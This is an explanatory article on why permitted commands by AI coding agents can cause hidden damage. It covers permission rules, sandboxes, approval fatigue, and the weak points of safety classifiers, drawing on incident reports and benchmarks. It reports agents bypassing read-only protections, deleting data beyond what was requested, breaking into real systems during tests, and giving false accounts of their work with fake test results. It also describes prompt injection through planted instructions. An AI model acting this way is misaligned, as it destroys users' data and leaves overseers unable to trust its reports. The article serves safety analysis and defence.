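# Hidden side effects of permitted actions by AI coding agents

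## Why permission to act does not settle what an action does

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. These agents often work on a programmer's machine with the programmer's own access to files, and rules determine which actions they may take. An action that the rules allow can still do damage, because its effect depends on files, settings and connected systems that the agent and its user may not have looked at. A hidden side effect is a change that neither the text of an action nor its reported result reveals.

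Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old build files and compile a program afresh, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. Make is a build tool that reads its instructions from the project's Makefile, where each named entry, or target, lists commands to run. By convention, the `clean` target deletes the output of earlier builds. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces a checking system called Caper, places this command in two workspaces that differ only in their Makefile. In one, `clean` deletes `build/`, which the next build will recreate. In the other, it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the saved history normally used to restore it. The request and the command are the same in both, so someone judging the command by its wording alone would have no reason to treat the two workspaces differently.

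### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives OpenAI's agent. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends the text to the model. The model can reply with a final message to the user or request a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

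The harness can check a call before carrying it out, but how much it can check depends on the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that harnesses offer built-in tools for common jobs, such as reading or editing a file, and a shell tool that runs any command line the model writes. A built-in edit call includes the file name and the new text, so the call itself shows the change. A shell command may start a script that starts another program, and the command line need not show what either of them does. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

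The check used to fall mainly to the user, who read the command and clicked to approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these approval prompts. On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, a classifier now does the check by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The classifier is a second model that allows or blocks each tool call. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the tools' outputs because an attacker could plant instructions in them. In the Makefile case, the classifier would therefore not receive the file's contents even if the agent had read them.

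The output returned at the end of each cycle is an unreliable record of what happened. Make normally prints each command as it runs, so the output would probably show the deletion of `src/`, but too late to prevent it, and the compile step would then fail because the source code was gone. But a Makefile can turn this printing off, and many harmful effects don't break anything immediately. Wu and colleagues also tested a request to run `make migrate`, which was supposed to update a database but also deleted three of its tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command.

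### State, action and configuration

Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, write the general relation as a probability:

P(next state | state, action, configuration)

In symbols, s_{t+1} ~ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, c), where the bar means "given". The state s_t is everything observable about the system at step t, a_t is the action, and c is the configuration, meaning the settings and rules that govern how the system responds. For a simple script, the distribution may assign all the probability to one outcome, but it covers several outcomes when timing, chance or a network affects the result.

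The setting is business software, where the state consists of records in linked database tables and the configuration consists of each customer's own rules, workflows and approval policies. Updating one field can trigger a rule that changes a second table, which triggers another rule, starts a deadline timer and schedules notifications. A single action may set off dozens of such steps. Administrators keep editing the rules, so the same update can have different consequences next month even if the underlying platform hasn't changed. The rules can at least be inspected, whereas researchers who work on predicting environments usually assume that the system must learn the dynamics from experience.

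The two Makefile workspaces fit the formula directly because the action is the same and c differs. On a programmer's machine, however, state and configuration are harder to separate, because a Makefile is an ordinary file that the agent may have permission to edit. An agent can therefore change c with an edit that looks harmless, and so change what an equally harmless-looking command does twenty steps later.

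A typical permission rule takes an action as its input, perhaps together with the file or address that the action names, and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". Unlike the formula, it does not take configuration into account. If a command is harmless under one configuration and destructive under another, the rule must either allow the destructive run or block the harmless one, which is a false block. Adding patterns to the rule changes which commands it allows or blocks, but the rule still can't distinguish the two runs. If it returns "ask", a person has to make the same choice from the same text.

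Some rules apply to files instead of commands. The operating system can refuse every write to `.git/`, whichever program attempts it, and this would save the history in the example. Protecting `src/` this way would be much harder, since a coding agent that can't write to the source code is of little use. Even knowing exactly what state an action will produce would not be enough to judge it, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, deleting the same files can be what one task requires and harmful in another.

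*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do to the things it can access directly, while its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those that pass through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but he has authority to read it as long as Alice, who does have permission, sends him copies. Working out a program's authority therefore requires knowing how the programs in between behave, as well as who may access what. A rule that allows an agent to run `make` grants permission to run that command, and with it the authority to do whatever the current Makefile can do with the user's account.

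### Rule-breaking, overreach and hidden effects

Stories of agents doing damage tend to run together three failures that have different remedies.

The plainest kind of misbehavior is rule-breaking, in which an agent takes an action that someone has forbidden. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions, cut them off partway and had another model continue them towards a chosen situation. In one situation, the agent needed to edit a file but got an error because it was read-only. All three models they tested sometimes bypassed the protection. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited this, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still did it.

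Overreach, which researchers also call "overeagerness", occurs when an agent takes an action that nobody has forbidden but the user did not want. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a problem of authorization, because users rarely list what is off-limits and the agent has to infer the limits from context. In a typical case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. The command's effect was clear. The wording of the prompt can make a large difference. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorized scope, and in 17.1% when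 the experimenters removed that statement.

An agent can choose an action that seems reasonable on the visible evidence, but the configuration can change what that action does. *ETAS* (2026), a paper on a programming language for agents, collects small examples from users' reports. One user who wanted a patch to review ran a tool with the option `--show-diffs`, which modified the files even though its name suggests that it only displays changes. A code review that Codex ran in read-only mode created an image outside the repository. Stating the scope more clearly would not have prevented either effect, and it would not solve the Makefile problem, since deleting build files was the scope.

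To distinguish hidden side effects from overreach, we can imagine the same request and command under the configuration that the user and agent assumed was in place. If the harm disappears, it came from a hidden effect. If the user would still object, the agent overreached.

Real cases are not always so clear, because an effect may be hidden only from an agent that has not looked. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that they tend to act before reading the relevant parts of a repository, or after misreading them. In Anthropic's log, an agent told to "cancel my job" searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent could not tell from the name that the job might be someone else's, but it could have asked.

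Evidence about what an agent knew can mislead. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which would make them a severe case of hidden effects. In September it withdrew much of that judgment. It had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the incident with altered evidence, and found that stronger signs of a real internet did not meaningfully change the model's behavior and that only unambiguous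 proof made it stop. The company now describes biased reasoning and recklessness. Nobody involved had noticed the misconfiguration, but the effect was far less hidden than the model's stated reasoning suggested.

### Effects elsewhere, later and on other people

An action's effects can be hard to find because they may occur elsewhere, appear later, or affect things that belong to someone else.

An effect is non-local in place when it lands in a different folder, machine or service from the one the command names. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents misusing files, and in 42% of those involving actual or demonstrated harm, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Harm can spread this way through links between folders. A Windows junction, for example, makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another one, and a deletion that follows the link empties the distant folder.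 SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes one large loss to this. Checking the project folder afterwards would miss such damage.

Non-locality in time means that a command's effect appears only at a later build, commit or restart. For example, a command might install a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at every commit, and leave the program's behavior unchanged until someone commits. Among the reports that recorded when users became aware of harm, most users noticed at once, but 10% noticed only later and 8% were still unaware, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key. These shares probably understate the delay because they come from public reports, and damage that nobody discovers seldom leads to one.

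A permitted action can also affect systems that belong to someone else, as the PyPI package did. Mythos 5 uploaded it from a test machine to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it over roughly an hour, including a security company's scanner. The model had no information about the company, and neither it nor the evaluators could have read the scanner's settings beforehand. Restoring the test machine to its earlier state would not have changed anything on the other 15 systems.

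### Four responses

An operator can do broadly four things, each of which acts on a different part of the formula. Limiting permissions narrows the actions available, or the part of the state that any action can change, so that a surprise does less damage. Reading dependencies finds the relevant part of c before the command runs, which in the opening example means opening the Makefile and following whatever it calls. Prediction uses a model of the environment to estimate the next state from the present state, the action and as much of the configuration as is available. Running and observing means executing the command in an isolated copy, instead of estimating its effects, and comparing the copy before and after to see what changed there.

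## What recorded damage shows about the causes

The cause of an accident determines which of these responses would have prevented it. "The agent deleted my files" can describe a forbidden command, an unwanted one, or a sensible one that deleted files because the folder was unusual. An investigator has to establish which action the agent took, what allowed it, what the agent did not know, and what would have revealed the missing information in time.

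The action means the exact command, with its arguments and the folder it ran in, preferably taken from a log, because agents often misreport what they did. What allowed it may be a permission rule, a user's click or the absence of any check. The missing knowledge should be a specific fact about state or configuration that would have changed the decision. Judging whether the loss was avoidable is the easiest step to get wrong, since almost any loss looks avoidable to someone who already knows the cause. The investigator has to name a check that the agent or its operator could reasonably have made beforehand. If there isn't one, better foresight would not have helped, and the remedy is to limit what the agent can access or to keep a backup it can't access.

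### Deletion through Windows junctions

Accounts of the loss of some 48,000 files in September 2026 are detailed enough to analyze, but they trace back to one developer's Reddit post. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

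SC Media UK reported that Claude Code was repairing software for analyzing historical stock-options data when the developer asked it to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. In Antipov's account, the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote one that deleted the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted files in the working project. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the working project. The deletion took 103 seconds. It also damaged the `.git` folder, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

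The agent recursively deleted a folder that it had good reason to delete. No account mentions a rule against it. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux layer. But a sandbox would probably not have saved the files, because the agent needed write access to the project to repair it.

The agent had missed that 614 of the folders were links of the kind Windows calls junctions. Some obvious precautions would not have revealed this. A printed list of the files to delete would have looked fine, because a path that passes through a junction still begins with the mirror's own folder name. A total of 55,550 files would not have seemed odd either, for a copy of a project with about 48,000. But Windows marks junctions with a special attribute, so a single command that lists them would have exposed the problem.

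If the junctions had been ordinary folders, the same script would have deleted only the mirror, so this was a hidden side effect, though the agent could have found it. The hazard was already public. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected up to March 2026, Claude Code followed junctions while removing extra working copies of a project and deleted the user's Windows profile folders.

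### Similar losses with other causes

Lost work after a cleanup is not by itself evidence of a hidden effect. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same Git repository. Thirty seconds later, all 29 active worktrees were gone, along with every uncommitted change in them. Gaubert had approved the agent's suggestion to "clean up" without examining it, which allowed the agent to go beyond the original request. The agent used the `--force` option throughout. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes, and `--force` overrides that refusal, so the effect was plain from the command. The agent may not have known which worktrees held unsaved work, but it would have found out if it had left out `--force`.

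Rule-breaking can look much the same to the user. In one report that Zhong and colleagues list, Codex deleted personal photos over two days while running without approval prompts, although the project's instruction file restricted deletion to the project folder. Codex did not have to discover the limit, because the user had written it down. But the limit was only text for the model to follow, and the harness did not enforce it.

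*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a report on OpenAI's forum, describes a Codex agent that tried to delete a small temporary folder and seems to have emptied the entire workspace. The command went through two Windows shells, PowerShell and then `cmd`, before it reached `rmdir`, the program that removes folders. The reporter's best guess is that the folder's name was lost along the way and `rmdir` ran on the workspace instead. The evidence is indirect. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, far longer than deleting a small folder should take. If the guess is right, the side effect was hidden even from someone who read the command carefully. Sending a harmless command that prints its arguments through the same two shells could have revealed the fault.

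A command that uses a variable also may not show what it will affect, because its target depends on the variable's value when the command runs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision".

The cause of some incidents is unclear. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes losing about 240 GB from a drive to which they had earlier redirected their Downloads, Documents and Videos folders. Zhong and colleagues include the same thread in their collection and record a loss of more than 370 GB there, with at least eight other users reporting the same behavior. A fault in the app probably explains so many losses better than one machine's folder settings, even though the redirected folders resemble the junctions. If so, users could not have discovered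 the risk by checking their own files.

Damage to a production database is more serious because customers depend on it. In *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots*, Ferreira reports a loss of two and a half years of records. Ferreira faults the developer, Grigorev, for granting wide permissions in a production environment and for assuming that Claude would understand what the existence of a second website meant. These explanations are compatible, since missing context can explain why the agent chose the action, and the permissions explain how the action could reach both the database and its snapshots. On that reading, the loss was a hidden side effect, because the agent misjudged what its action would affect rather than what Grigorev wanted. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* cites a similar case from Business Insider, in which a founder said that the agent in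 Cursor, a code editor, had deleted his startup's database.

The database and junction cases also share a weakness in recovery, because a backup can't protect against an unexpected action that can reach it. Whatever deleted the database could also reach its snapshots, and the project's Git history was inside the folder tree that the script was deleting.

### What 290 public reports have in common

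Single incidents don't show which kinds of damage are common. Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to find out, using 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61).

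The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, meaning someone had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 were weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest.

In the 207 incidents and exploits, unwanted writing to files was slightly more common than deletion, at 44% against 39%. For example, agents replaced source code with placeholders or emptied files. The remaining 17% were leaks of passwords, keys and other secrets. Harm beyond the project fell about equally on system files (15% of cases), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%).

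In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, with fake test results or made-up recovery steps. By contrast, 83% of the users whose awareness is known noticed the harm immediately. So the damage was often obvious to anyone who looked at the files, but not from the output that the harness returned to the model. The same team built a file system, YoloFS, to supply that missing information.

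Among cases with a known outcome, 23% ended in total loss of the affected data and 17% in partial loss, typically of work that the user hadn't committed to Git. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair, sometimes with one Git command.

The researchers then looked for causes across all 290 reports and grouped the causes by the role at fault. A single report can involve several causes, so the counts overlap.

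| Role | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Wrong action: wrong goal (76), wrong scope (50) or incorrect use of a tool (27) | 130 |
| | Failure to follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| | Following an attacker's planted instructions | 21 |
| Harness (218) | Guardrail failure: shell commands bypassing a rule (77), filters blind to effects (52) or a badly fitting sandbox (41) | 147 |
| | Rigid policy, either too loose or too strict | 130 |
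| User (105) | Automatic approval of everything | 80 |
| | Approval prompts that did not show the effect | 31 |

The harness was a contributing cause in 75% of the reports, the model in 58% and the user in 36%, but this doesn't mean that harnesses cause three quarters of the damage. The counts include the 83 weaknesses, and many entries in the list are complaints about approval prompts that reappear after the user has chosen "don't ask again". Most of the reports also come from GitHub issue trackers, which exist for reporting software faults.

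In 38 reports, the model did not follow an instruction it had received. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the text sent to the model when it shortened a long session to make room. A model that followed instructions more reliably would fix only the first problem.

This scheme has no label for hidden side effects. The nearest labels are for filters that don't take effects into account and for uninformative prompts. Both describe the missing safeguard but don't identify the missing fact, so finding it requires going back to the individual reports. In one, Anthropic's Cowork agent copied a folder of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The files on the disk were only empty placeholders for documents in Apple's iCloud storage, so the agent had copied placeholders, and the user lost 110 documents. Checking the size of the copies before deleting anything would have revealed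 the problem.

In another report, a user interrupted Claude Code, and its shell lost track of the current folder. The command `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder, then ran at the top of the project instead of in a subfolder for build output. The agent was missing a piece of state, its current folder, which the command `pwd` would have printed.

A third agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell reads an unquoted `~` as shorthand for that folder. This was an ordinary mistake rather than a hidden effect, since anyone who knows the shell's rules could have predicted the result from the command alone.

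### What the reports cannot show about rates

These percentages don't measure how often agents' commands cause harm, because public reports don't include the total number of commands that agents ran. The difference between Claude Code's 97 reports and Codex's 61 may reflect only how many people use each product and where they complain.

Even the shares within the collection are skewed. People have little reason to post about a deletion they reversed with one Git command, so the 40% share of unrecoverable cases is probably too high for accidents in general. The cases in which the affected user never noticed come from security researchers, so they provide almost no evidence of how many ordinary accidents go unnoticed.

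### Misbehavior in routine tasks

In controlled tests, the total number of runs is known, so researchers can calculate how often misbehavior occurs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* contains about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real code repositories. Some ask the agent to write a missing function, some to delete files or move code between them, and some to run or test a function. The tests look for 11 kinds of misbehavior. A program detects seven of them by comparing the code and files before and after the run, and a language model judges the other four by reading the session log.

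One of the four is environment integrity. The judge flags a run if the agent changed its working environment more than the task required, for example by installing packages or by running `git checkout`, which can replace files with another version. On tasks that involved running or testing code, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had a violation rate of 53% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The same model had a rate of 11% in the harness smolagents and 5% in Agno, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had 16.5% in OpenHands. The researchers trace part of the difference to OpenHands' file tool, which combines reading and writing and so gives the agent write access even when it only needs to read.

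The figures for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more informative because that agent nearly always finished the job, so someone who checked only for task completion would have seen almost nothing wrong. In tasks that involved running or testing code, it missed the objective in only 0.5%, but it violated environment integrity in 28% and left files that nobody had asked for in 79%.

In the same study, agents failed the check on reading the necessary files in up to 98.5% of cases. The highest rate came from Gemini-2.5-Flash in Agno, which also failed to complete 97.5% of the same tasks, so Claude Code's 73.5% failure rate on the check is more informative. But the check counts two opposite faults together, since a run fails if the agent skips a required file or opens files it didn't need.

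The judge's reliability varies by measure. On 200 runs that people had also labeled, its labels matched theirs in 92.5% of cases for environment integrity and 96.5% for file reading. The match was only 72% for whether the agent had followed its instructions, which is a reason to treat Claude Code's 0.5% with caution.

Most of the recorded damage is overreach rather than a hidden side effect, since anyone reading a command that installs a package can see what it does. However, the package can also change what later commands do.

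The researchers attributed the misbehavior more to agents misusing their tools than to a lack of knowledge. When they added written rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files, average misbehavior hardly changed, going from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Their own system, CODE-KIT, which picks a small set of rules and purpose-built tools for each task, reduced the averages to 6.1% and 12.3%.

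But the results don't cleanly separate the two explanations. In smolagents, the written rules alone cut file-reading failures from 52% to 39%, so telling the agent to look did make it look more often. Part of CODE-KIT's benefit may also come from supplying knowledge, since two of its five tools trace references and analyze dependencies.

### Danger placed in the workspace

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a second benchmark, which comes closer to hidden effects. In its 716 tasks, the danger lies in the project or the choice of method rather than in an openly harmful request. Each task runs in its own isolated container with source code, settings and other project files. The team based 455 tasks on earlier benchmarks, published security flaws and everyday working practice, then produced the other 261 by varying templates.

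In 289 of the tasks, someone has planted malicious instructions in the project's files or in the output of a tool. Another 186 have no attacker, but the agent can choose between a safe method and a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. The remaining 241 tasks contain a warning in a README file, a code comment or a setting, which shows that an otherwise reasonable request is unsafe in that workspace. For example, resetting a database is routine in development but disastrous in production, and the agent can only tell which environment it is in by checking the workspace. These tasks are the closest to the Makefile example.

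Scoring relies mainly on fixed rules. A program compares the agent's commands with a list of harmful patterns for the task, and checks the resulting changes for destroyed files, leaked data and unauthorized access. A language model then looks for harm that the rules miss, such as damage that builds up over several steps that are each harmless on their own. The model can add a violation but can't cancel one that the rules found. The main measure is the share of runs with a violation. It excludes runs in which the agent did no harm but failed at the task or refused it needlessly, because otherwise an agent could earn a good score by doing nothing.

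Hu and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows the violation rates, in percent, for the two closed models and the best and worst open models.

| Model | All tasks | Planted instructions | Risky shortcuts | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7 | 43.7 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| GLM-5 | 71.0 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 75.9 | 91.9 |

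All 13 models did worst on the tasks with warnings, where the overall rate was 82.5%, compared with 70.1% for planted instructions and 68.3% for shortcuts. Opus 4.6 had a clear advantage when there was an attacker, but a much smaller one when the danger lay in an ordinary note or setting. Refusal training doesn't seem to carry over either. Opus 4.6 gave unsafe responses in 0.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in none on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. But in SABER's tasks the user asks for something reasonable, so there is usually nothing to refuse at the start.

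Every task contains a hazard, so 54.7% is an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 commits a violation when a hazard is present, not of how often it does so in everyday work. Running or even recommending an action on the harmful list counts as a violation, whether or not it causes damage. These caveats don't easily explain why Opus 4.6, which had the best result of any model, completed only 31% of its runs safely.

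Hu and colleagues also sorted the harmful runs by cause, attributing 47.7% to misunderstanding the task, 25.4% to following planted instructions, and 25.1% to carrying out a harmful operation on request. The size of the first group fits the idea that agents often lack a relevant fact. But a violation rate doesn't show whether an agent never opened the README or read the warning and went ahead anyway, and better reading would help only the agent that never opened it. In 9% of Opus 4.6's harmful runs, the model recognized the risk only after the harm.

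The harness mattered less here than in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR. When the researchers repeated 100 of the tasks in three harnesses, the average violation rates were 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%. One likely reason is that every task gives the agent a shell, which can do nearly everything regardless of what other tools the agent has.

SABER's containers don't reproduce cloud permissions, long-running services or machines with several users, so the benchmark can't measure the kind of loss that Grigorev suffered. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested in both benchmarks, but newer models don't necessarily have lower violation rates. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed or needlessly refused 13.8% of tasks, compared with 26.1% for the older DeepSeek-V3, but its violation rate was higher, at 79.6% compared with 72.4%.

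## Setting permissions before the agent starts

Newer models don't reliably do less damage, so an operator has reason to start by limiting what the agent can access rather than relying on its judgment. Under the usual rule, least privilege, a program should have only the privileges its job requires (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). *SkillScope* (2026) applies the rule to each task separately, because access that one task needs can be excessive for another.

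Containment has an advantage over every kind of foresight, which is that nobody has to know what a command will do. Let R be everything that the agent's commands can change or disclose, and let L(R) be the loss from destroying or publishing all of it. Then for any state s, action a and configuration c,

loss(s, a, c) ≤ L(R)

The operator can estimate the right-hand side without reading any Makefiles. However, R has to include whatever the agent can affect through other programs, which is Miller and Shapiro's point about authority. For a coding agent, R also includes the source code the agent is supposed to edit, so the bound can be high.

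Some effects can't be undone. As Zhong and colleagues put it, nobody can unread a leaked credential. Replacing a password stops further use but doesn't recover what someone has already copied. Wu and colleagues run commands in a copy of the workspace that they can roll back, but they still disconnect the copy from the network because a rollback can't retrieve data that has already left. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can misuse a credential that the operator never issued. This holds however the agent reasons, so it should remain true as agents become more capable.

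A method that predicts or observes effects therefore has to prevent harm inside the permission boundary or make it safe to widen the boundary, neither of which the boundary can do by itself.

### What each mechanism controls

A path rule sets which files the harness's built-in tools may read or change. It can, for example, stop the edit tool from changing `.env`, a file that often holds passwords. The harness runs these tools itself, so it can enforce the rule whatever the model writes. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude attempts but don't change what Claude Code allows. Path rules don't cover a program that the agent starts from the shell, because that program opens files on its own.

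Harnesses filter shell commands by comparing each command's text with a list of patterns, so the filters can't distinguish between the two Makefiles. Guardrail failures, including this kind, contributed to about half of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, regardless of how the command was written. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on Linux uses bubblewrap, which limits a program's view of the file system, and seccomp, which limits its requests to the operating system. The same limits apply to any scripts and programs that the command starts, so the sandbox also covers actions that aren't visible in the command's text. But if the sandbox leaves a folder writable, it allows unwanted writes there as well as wanted ones.

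By default, Codex lets commands write to the project but keeps `.git/` read-only. In the Makefile example, this would save the history but not uncommitted work. However, an ordinary commit also writes to `.git/`, so it needs approval to run outside the sandbox.

A sandbox on the user's machine can't control what a remote service does with a request that gets through. That limit has to come from the credential (the password or token that the service accepts). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub with an older type of access token that has the broad "repo" scope. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can access. A task that involves reading one repository needs almost none of this access.

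Codex's cloud version makes some secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies. It removes them before the agent starts, so no later command can disclose them from that environment.

### Defaults in six harnesses

The main harnesses combine these mechanisms differently. The table is based on a comparison by Zhong and colleagues, with the Claude Code and Codex entries updated from Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's documentation. The second and third columns cover built-in tools.

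| Harness | Edits in the project | Edits outside the project | Default rules in the shell filter | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allowed | Classifier decides | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex | Allowed | Asks | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Denied | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | None | On, with fallback |
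| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Denied | 122 | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness can ask the user to let it run outside.

Claude Code now relies mainly on review. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, and the classifier checks most shell commands. Automated runs, which have no user to ask, start in Manual mode and reject any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged approval in advance.

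Codex relies mainly on containment. Its commands run in the sandbox with the network off, and nobody reviews a command unless it needs to go outside the sandbox. The user then decides whether to allow it, or a second agent does if the operator has turned on auto-review. OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own staff, turns on auto-review and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

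### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called "purposefully conservative". Users accepted 93% of these requests in Anthropic's early figures and 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment.

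In one coding study, 1,053 professional testers were hired without being told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was switched to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People call this decline approval fatigue.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better on code they care about. But the danger in the experiment was plain from the text, which made it easier to spot than a hidden side effect. A user can read `make migrate` carefully and still not see which tables it will delete.

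Fatigue also weakens the other mechanisms. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter, such as Python, and so permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. OpenAI argues that frequent prompts also hurt productivity, because a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for someone to authorize a routine web request.

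Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The gap suggests that operators should save human approval for a few large decisions, although a plan may simply contain more to disagree with.

### Auto mode

Auto mode handles actions in three tiers. Tools that only read or search run without a classifier check, as do commands the user has allowed with a narrow rule. The harness sets aside any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Edits inside the project also skip the classifier, because the user can review them through version control. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

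The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning re-examines whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic tested both on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
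| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. These are cases of overreach, so the 17% doesn't measure how often auto mode misses a hidden effect.

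Whether the classifier can catch a hidden effect depends largely on where the code came from. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier receives both calls and can judge the script. It doesn't receive a Makefile that was already in the project, which helps explain why auto mode allowed `make migrate` in Wu and colleagues' test.

Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier some of the facts it lacked. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. Before a push sends code off the machine, a check determines whether the destination is public. Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions. The main change afterwards was to add context of this kind, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

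Auto mode is clearly safer than manual approval by an inattentive user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the work. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

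### CARE, a checker for single commands

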